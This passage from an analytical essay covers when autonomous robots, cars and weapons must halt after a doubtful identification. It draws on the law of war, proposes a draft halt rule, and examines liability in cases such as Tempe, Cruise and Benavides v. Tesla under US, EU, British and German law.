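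Finally, the duty in war begins when a mistake "becomes apparent". That may be fair to a pilot who sees a target for two seconds, but a car's sensors run all the time, and regulators can require the software to compare their readings. In the Cruise crash, arguably nothing was apparent to the software, although a camera showed the woman's legs. A better test for machines is whether they could have detected the error with the sensors and checks that the rules required. If the test covered only the sensors fitted, a manufacturer could reduce its duty by fitting fewer cameras.

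### Whether safety engineering is already stricter

A safety engineer might object that civilian industry has little to learn from the law of war. Light curtains already stop robots without identifying anything, and some safety functions have numerical limits on dangerous failures, while the law of war sets no such limits. The duty also has a discouraging record, as the delay at headquarters during the Kunduz attack shows.

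The objection is right for robots in fenced areas, where a rule about doubtful identifications should never replace presence sensing. It is less convincing for machines that can't stop for everything they meet. The UN text of 2026 forbids automated cars from causing collisions, which is stricter than anything in Article 57, but it doesn't specify what a car should do when a label it has assigned becomes doubtful. ISO 21448 gives guidance only on development and testing.

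The law of war adds a trigger that these civilian rules lack: new evidence against an identification the machine is already acting on. Engineers still have to work out how strong the evidence must be and how early the machine must respond, because the law of war can't provide numbers for either.

### A draft rule

A rule based on the lessons that survive these differences could read:

1. Until the last moment to stop, the machine keeps checking what its action depends on. For a target, this is the identification. For an obstacle, it is the assumption that the path will stay clear.
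2. The machine doesn't touch a target without positive evidence that the target is not a person. If new evidence contradicts the identification, it halts.
3. It treats an unidentified object in or near its path as a person who may move. It slows down early enough to stop or steer clear, and doesn't wait for a human answer before it brakes.
4. A halt suspends the action if a stated check can resolve the doubt. It cancels the action if the target has proved wrong or the machine may have touched someone.
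5. After a cancellation, a person decides whether to restart, using evidence gathered since the halt. If that person doesn't answer or can't tell, the machine stays where it is.
6. If a machine can't meet these requirements, it must run more slowly, with less force or somewhere else.

The rule needs exceptions for places such as rail crossings, where staying put may be the greater danger.

#### A sack that moves

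A warehouse robot is unloading sacks from a pallet. Its software labels the next object "sack" with 97% confidence, and the arm moves towards it at 1 m/s. Before the arm reaches it, the object shifts 5 cm sideways. It may be a sack that slumped when the robot lifted the one next to it, or the back of a worker bending over the pallet. Because the movement casts doubt on the label, the robot has to halt despite the high confidence.

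Suppose the robot's gripper is moving at 1 m/s, and the robot takes 0.1 s to react and another 0.3 s to brake evenly to a standstill. The gripper travels 10 cm before braking begins and another 15 cm during braking. If it is 60 cm away when the object moves, it stops 35 cm short. If it is only 20 cm away, it hits the object at 0.58 m/s. Approaching at 0.25 m/s over the last 25 cm would cut the stopping distance to about 3 cm but add 0.75 s to each pick, reducing the output of a robot that handles ten sacks a minute by about 11%. The robot doesn't need to slow down if presence sensing already keeps people away from the pallet.

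The halt is only a suspension at first. The robot shouldn't resume just because the object has stopped moving, since a person can also keep still. The stated check could be a thermal camera reading, or a picture sent to an employee who can answer "sack", "not a sack" or "can't tell". If the object is a sack, the robot carries on. If it is a worker, the robot cancels the pick, and someone restarts the robot after checking that the worker is clear.

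If one sack in 50 slumps and each answer takes 20 seconds, a robot handling 600 sacks an hour loses four minutes an hour. The company could reduce this loss by letting the robot ignore movement next to a sack it has just lifted, but a worker in that spot would be less protected.

#### An unidentified shape in the lane

A car is travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) when its sensors detect a low shape in its lane, 60 m ahead. The classifier gives no label. Under the rule, the car treats the shape as a possible fallen person and immediately slows at 2 m/s² without asking a passenger or a remote assistant.

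Suppose a car travelling at 14 m/s detects a shape 60 m ahead. If it reacts in 0.3 s and can brake at 7 m/s², it needs 18.2 m to stop, so at that speed it can examine the shape for 3 s before it has to brake. If it instead slows to 8 m/s over those 3 s, it covers 33 m and is then 27 m from the shape. It now needs only 7 m to stop, so it can examine the shape for another 2.5 s, and from closer up.

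If its sensors all identify the shape as a flattened carton by then, the car can continue. Otherwise it stops, and the trip stays suspended until the shape is gone or the car has room to pass it with the clearance it would give a person. The stop gives a remote assistant time to study the images and help. If the car may have touched the shape, it doesn't move until someone has looked under the car.

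The same shape on the pavement would call for less caution. Cars pass pedestrians there without stopping, and an unidentified shape needs no more room than a pedestrian.

On a fast road, the rule limits the car's speed. If the sensors can detect low shapes only within 60 m, a car with these brakes can stop in time at speeds up to 27 m/s (97 km/h), with no margin. An operator that wanted to go faster would need longer-range sensors.

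The rule would not help if the classifier had confidently labelled a motionless shape "carrier bag". A car should therefore avoid driving over anything large enough to be a child, whatever its label.

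## Who is liable when a halt comes too late

When a machine stops too late, several people have often contributed to the delay. One engineer may have chosen the sensors and another the halt threshold, a remote employee may have answered slowly, and a fleet owner may have put off replacing the brakes. Before a court can decide who should pay, it has to work out who controlled each part of the delay.

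| Cause of the delay | Who usually controlled it | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Late recognition | The manufacturer that chose the sensors and trained the software | Raw sensor data and the labels the software assigned |
| Threshold set too high | The manufacturer's engineers and managers | Software settings, test results, internal messages about false stops |
| Late or unclear handover | The manufacturer or the company that runs the fleet | The time and wording of each alert or question |
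| Slow human | The driver or remote employee, and any employer who trained them badly | Video of the person, steering and pedal inputs |
| Weak brakes | The manufacturer, or an owner who skipped maintenance | Brake pressure and deceleration |

A robotaxi company that develops its own software and employs its own remote staff controls most of the causes of a late halt. Control is more divided in a factory, where one firm makes the robot arm, another decides where to put the scanner, and the employer sends an inspector inside the fence.

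### Preventing an injury or only reducing it

Courts generally ask whether the injury would have happened anyway. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 20 m/s began braking a third of a second too late to stop for a person in its lane. It would have stopped in time without the 0.5 s wait between recognising the error and commanding a halt, or if the software had recognised the error 0.4 s sooner, so both delays caused the collision. If the brakes had responded instantly instead of after 0.2 s, the car would still have hit the person, but at 6.0 m/s instead of 9.6 m/s.

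These contributions can't be added up, because removing the wait would have eliminated all of the impact energy and removing the brake lag would have eliminated about 61% of it. A court that divides the damages between the parties therefore has to judge how badly each behaved, as well as measure how long each one's delay lasted.

If an earlier halt would only have softened the impact, the manufacturer may still be liable for the extra injury. Deaths are harder to deal with because the victim might have died anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of pedestrians hit at 60 km/h die, compared with 15% at 40 km/h. A car kills someone at 60 km/h, although a timely halt would have slowed it to 40 km/h. If everyone who would die at the lower speed would also die at the higher one, the chance that the victim would have survived is

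1 − 0.15/0.50 = 70%.

Civil courts in the United States and England usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, so a 70% chance is enough. If the car would only have slowed to 50 km/h, a speed at which 30% of people hit die, the chance is 40%. The claim for the death could then fail, even though the delay made the death much more likely.

In the Tempe crash, the car suppressed braking for one second when it was already too late to avoid hitting the pedestrian, so the delay mainly affected how hard the car hit her. The car's earlier failure to predict her path more likely caused the collision.

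### Negligence and design defect in the United States

American claims over a late halt fall mainly under state law. A victim who sues for negligence must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. In 1947 the federal judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* times the loss *L*, or

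*B* < *PL*.

The expected-cost rule for stopping makes a similar comparison, with false stops as the burden. If a company's threshold implied that hitting a pedestrian was only ten times as bad as a false stop, a jury could treat this as evidence of negligence. But jurors don't have to calculate anything, and a company memo weighing deaths against passenger comfort may anger them even if the threshold was sensible.

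A claim for design defect concerns the product, so the victim doesn't have to show that the engineers were careless. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided or reduced the danger. The second test makes it easier for a manufacturer to argue that braking earlier would have caused too many false stops.

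An injured factory worker usually can't sue the employer, because workers' compensation pays benefits regardless of fault and replaces most such claims. The worker can still sue the company that made or installed the robot. That company may therefore be sued over a late stop that the employer largely caused, for example by disabling a scanner.

### The aftermath of Tempe and San Francisco

No court decided whether Uber should have suppressed braking for a second. Uber settled with the pedestrian's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash and did not disclose the terms. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. She recommended further expert analysis of what the operator would or should have seen, and when.

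Prosecutors later charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Police had calculated that she could have stopped about 13 m short of the pedestrian if she had been watching the road. That is good evidence that her inattention was a cause, but not that it was the only one. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury compared her delay with the software's.

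After its car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, Cruise lost its driverless permits in California. The state's motor vehicle department considered the cars unsafe and also said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The financial penalties that followed were for what the company had told officials:

| Authority | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
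| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Crash reports that left out the dragging |
| US Justice Department, November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report intended to influence a federal investigation |

Cruise's penalties total about $2.1 million. Press reports put its settlement with the pedestrian at $8 million to $12 million. The settlement set no standard for how long a car must stay halted after a collision. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

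### The Benavides verdict

In 2025, a Florida jury came closer to ruling on a late halt, although the case concerned driver assistance, so a human was legally the driver throughout. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was approaching a T-junction in Key Largo in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through the junction at 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

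According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV. It gave no audible warning and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 s before impact and displayed a visual alert, but the reason was not recorded. The failure therefore came after detection, either because the software didn't treat what it had detected as a reason to brake or because something prevented it from braking.

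Tesla argued that the emergency braking was designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a stationary one. It also argued that McGee had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. Autopilot had been set to hold 45 mph on that road, and about 66 seconds before the crash the car displayed a warning that it would not brake while he overrode it. The two sides disagreed about whether the override also disabled emergency braking, and the judge left that question to the jury.

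#### Whether braking would have prevented the crash

Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that an annotated video made from the car's data shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet (52 m) away and a pedestrian about 116 feet (35 m) away. At 62 mph, the car would cover these distances in 1.9 s and 1.3 s. The table estimates what different responses could have achieved, assuming the brakes act at once and slow the car at 7 m/s².

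| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| The car brakes when it detects the vehicle | Impact at 6.5 m/s (24 km/h) |
| The car brakes when it detects the pedestrian | Impact at 16.5 m/s (60 km/h) |
| The car sounds an alarm when it detects the vehicle, and the driver brakes 1.5 s later | Impact at 25 m/s (90 km/h) |
| The car is travelling at 45 mph and brakes when it detects the vehicle | Stops 23 m short |

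Braking slightly harder, at 7.4 m/s², would have stopped the car just short of the SUV in the first case. The second would have required almost 11 m/s², more than most cars can manage. Whether an earlier halt would have prevented the crash therefore depends on which detection should have triggered it. An alarm at 170 feet would have achieved little, but the owner's manual described a warning system that monitored up to 525 feet ahead. A warning at that distance would have given McGee 3.8 seconds to start braking.

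McGee also contributed heavily to the crash. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed, and the last row shows how much his acceleration mattered. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that braking or an audible warning on detection would have avoided the crash or at least significantly reduced the impact speed. The judge allowed this testimony because an expert's opinion has to be reliable but doesn't have to be certain.

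#### What the jury decided

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's argument that McGee was the only cause of the crash. According to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025), she wrote that his admission that he had driven unsafely didn't make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation but let the jury consider design defect and failure to warn.

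In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which were Tesla's share of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

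Being bystanders helped the plaintiffs' case. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that a driver who was mostly at fault would have collected nothing in most states.

The jury did not set a time by which the car should have braked. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads and should have monitored their attention better. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention, but he could usually restore it within minutes by parking briefly. A jury could hold Tesla responsible on either ground without deciding anything about the last two seconds.

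#### The appeal

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region.

In *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports Tesla, arguing that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane would make cars brake for phantom hazards and risk rear-end collisions. That risk is real, and a court that ignored it could push manufacturers towards braking thresholds that are too low. But the argument fits this crash poorly, because the annotated video shows the car's planned path running straight through the SUV, and an object on the planned path is a much stronger reason to brake than one beside it.

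Bloom held that under Florida law the plaintiffs only had to meet the consumer-expectations test and didn't need to prove that a better design existed. The Chamber describes both tests as part of Florida law and argues that the claim fails under either. If the appeals court requires proof of an alternative design, later plaintiffs may have to show how often their proposed braking rule would cause false stops.

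Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Based on Tesla's share, that limit would be about $128 million. The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence of defects and of a misled driver (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

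### The European Union's new liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes it easier to prove a claim against the maker of a complex machine. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

Liability doesn't depend on fault, and software counts as a product. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that a later update introduces. The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

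- the claimant has presented a plausible case, and the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court orders it to
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal or foreseeable use

The second presumption is of limited use after a misclassification, because the vehicle rules don't specify how uncertain a classification must be before a car should brake. The third may cover a car that drives into a pedestrian in broad daylight, but a car that brakes 0.3 s late has not obviously malfunctioned. Victims will probably rely more on a further provision for cases of great technical complexity. Under it, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but proving them remains excessively difficult even after disclosure. The manufacturer can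 rebut any of these presumptions.

The manufacturer also has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, although member states may restrict this. The defence might apply to an unknown kind of failure, but it would be weak for a high-confidence misclassification, since engineers have long known that classifiers make such errors.

In Benavides, Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensatory damages under Florida law. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim doesn't shrink because someone else also contributed to the harm. A manufacturer in Tesla's position could owe the whole $129 million and would then have to recover the driver's share from him. Its total could still be lower than Tesla's in Florida, because the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

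### Britain and Germany

Britain separates punishment from compensation. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised car, called the user-in-charge, can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. The company that obtained the authorisation answers instead to the regulator, which can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. The company also commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies certain safety information.

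The immunity normally ends when the person takes control or when the time allowed for responding to a transition demand runs out. Suppose the car allows ten seconds and hits someone before the person takes over. The immunity still applies if the impact comes six seconds after the demand, but not if it comes at twelve. Even then, the car must be designed to cope safely if nobody responds. A silent failure produces no demand, so the immunity continues up to the impact.

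This immunity isn't available yet. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027. The compensation rules come from a 2018 Act, under which the insurer pays the victim if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim doesn't have to prove why the car braked late. No car had qualified for this scheme when Parliament passed the 2024 Act.

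Under the rules in force in Germany, the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner or the company that runs it, is liable without fault for injuries that its operation causes. Only force majeure excuses the keeper, and a software error doesn't qualify. For automated driving, the law limits compensation for death and injury to €10 million per accident, twice the ordinary limit. The keeper's insurer pays and can then seek reimbursement from the manufacturer.

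German law presumes that a human driver was at fault, but the driver can rebut this. Someone using a system that lets them look away must take over without delay when it signals them to, or when obvious circumstances show that it no longer works as intended. A driverless car has a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate it or approve its manoeuvres remotely. The victim must prove that the supervisor was at fault, and the supervisor's main statutory duties begin when the car sends a signal. The supervisor would therefore seldom be liable if the car failed without sending one.

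The British and German schemes suit victims better than litigation over the exact cause. But because the insurer or keeper pays first, the schemes alone give manufacturers little reason to make their machines halt sooner. That incentive depends on whether the insurer can later prove that the software was defective.

### Which records show the delay

An ordinary crash recorder stores speed, braking and steering for a few seconds. It can show when the brakes came on, but not how the software classified the object. Under UN Regulation No. 157, automated lane-keeping systems must also record events such as transition demands and emergency manoeuvres. Those records help investigators examine a late handover, but they don't contain the software's classifications either.

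Even a complete log of labels shows only when the software recognised its error, not when it could have. To find that out, investigators need the raw sensor data, which they can run through other software or show to a person. They also need the program version and settings that the car was using. The manufacturer usually holds all of these. Fortune (2018) reported that, after the Tempe crash, the NTSB had to rely on Uber for data on how the car had been operating.

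The Benavides case almost went to trial without the decisive recording. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla moments after the crash and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it didn't have the data. In 2024, a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered the snapshot from a copy of the car's Autopilot computer and confirmed that Tesla had received it.

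Tesla then said that the data had been on its servers all along and called its own handling clumsy. Bloom found insufficient evidence that the failure was intentional, but ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' recovery costs. Tesla's lawyer argued that the recording helped the company because it showed that an attentive driver had time to react. The plaintiffs used the same recording to show that the car had detected the hazard and done nothing. Both arguments can be right, so a jury could divide the fault.

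The hacker says he could not extract such data from a newer Tesla. Under the new EU directive, a court could presume that a product was defective if its manufacturer failed to disclose such data. German law requires cars with automated driving to record changes of control, takeover requests and technical faults, and lets victims obtain this data for their claims. The records are usually kept for six months, or for three years if there was an accident.

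A useful rule would require a car to record its sensor data, labels, confidence scores and commands from about 30 seconds before a crash until it moves off again. The Cruise car's decision to pull over came after the impact, so a recorder that stopped at the first contact would have missed the second error. An independent body should keep a copy, because the company that made the decisions would benefit most if the data were lost.

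### State responsibility for a mistaken attack

A state is responsible under international law if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations, and the acts of its armed forces are attributable to it. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that these acts unquestionably include strikes an autonomous weapon carries out without its user intending them. Otherwise, an army could avoid responsibility by letting software choose the target.

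The dispute is about whether an honest mistake breaches the rule against attacking civilians. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, imagines an automatic weapon protecting a base. Villagers fleeing at night approach the base with machetes and ignore warnings. In one version, the commander authorises fire after sentries confirm that the villagers look hostile, while in the other the weapon fires by itself.

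Some lawyers regard the rule as objective and conclude that the state has breached it in both versions because the victims were civilians. Others argue that "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intent, which an honest and reasonable mistake excludes. Pacholska finds modest support for the second view, including a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission. Payments to victims don't settle the matter, because states often pay without admitting responsibility, even after obvious violations. The United States paid $4.5 million to the families of those hurt or killed in the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade and another $28 million for the building.

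The dispute matters less if a halt came late, because a state that breached its duty to verify the target or suspend the attack is responsible for that breach even if the soldiers' mistake was honest. Pacholska cites the Kunduz attack as a case where failed precautions also led to a finding that the principle of distinction had been violated.

### Why an honest mistake may leave nobody guilty

A war crime requires more than a breach by the state. Under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's treaty, someone must have intentionally directed an attack against civilians or civilian objects. A mistake of fact excludes guilt if it removes the required intent or knowledge. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully", which the Yugoslavia tribunal interpreted in *Galić* to include recklessness. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough under either treaty.

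The duty to suspend an attack can begin long before anyone has the guilty mind required for a war crime. Near Djakovica, for example, a commander who waited 20 minutes after the first doubt about the convoy could have breached that duty without committing a war crime.

Liability changes once someone learns of the mistake. A gunner who keeps firing after learning that the building is a hospital chooses to attack it with every further round. If a munition is already in flight and its operator knowingly leaves it on course, the fault is an omission. Gaeta notes that a criminal act can be an omission, but a prosecutor would also have to prove that the operator could still have stopped the strike.

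Knowledge can also be spread over so many people that nobody knows enough to be held liable. The committee that reviewed the embassy bombing thought the aircrew should not be held responsible for being given the wrong target, and that senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible for wrong information from another agency. After Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none. The general who presented the findings said the term "war crime" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

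### The dispute over a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines will inevitably make mistakes that neither their makers nor their users can foresee. Society must then, in his view, either accept harm that nobody is responsible for or stop using the machines. Lawyers have since applied this dilemma to autonomous weapons.

Gaeta rejects the objection that only the machine acted. She argues that the user always performs the physical act of the crime, even if the weapon strikes something the user didn't intend. But a court must still find intent, and a user who could not foresee the strike may lack it.

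Programmers are even harder to convict. A war crime must be linked to a particular armed conflict, and according to Gaeta, programmers usually work in peacetime and their work has no such link. Marta Bo disagrees, arguing that programmers partly decide how a weapon will behave and that their control continues after someone activates it. She thinks they could be responsible if they were able to foresee the risk of a crime. A commander's liability for subordinates doesn't cover a weapon's mistakes, because it requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and a weapon can't commit one.

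Pacholska replies that the difficulty is older than artificial intelligence. In her example, sentries and a commander make the mistake themselves, and still nobody may be criminally guilty. She concludes that the difficulty comes from unclear rules on mistakes and that the state remains responsible through the commander who authorised the weapon. She would treat weapons that could rewrite their own rules of operation much like organs of the state, if armies ever fielded them.

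Her comparison is convincing for a single mistake with a weapon that someone supervises. An autonomous weapon widens the gap in practice, because there may be no gunner who receives the evidence and could become guilty by ignoring it. Paul Scharre has also warned that the same software flaw can exist in every copy of a weapon, so one unforeseen error could cause many unlawful strikes. Criminal law could punish commanders who recklessly choose a weapon they can't stop, but a prosecutor would need a treaty or national law that covers recklessness.

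A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty, but that responsibility is difficult to enforce. International courts usually need a state's consent to hear a case, and few victims can bring one themselves. Victims also have less access to evidence than the plaintiffs in Miami, who could recover a computer from the wreck. A munition normally destroys its computer when it explodes, and the army that launched it keeps any data the munition transmitted.
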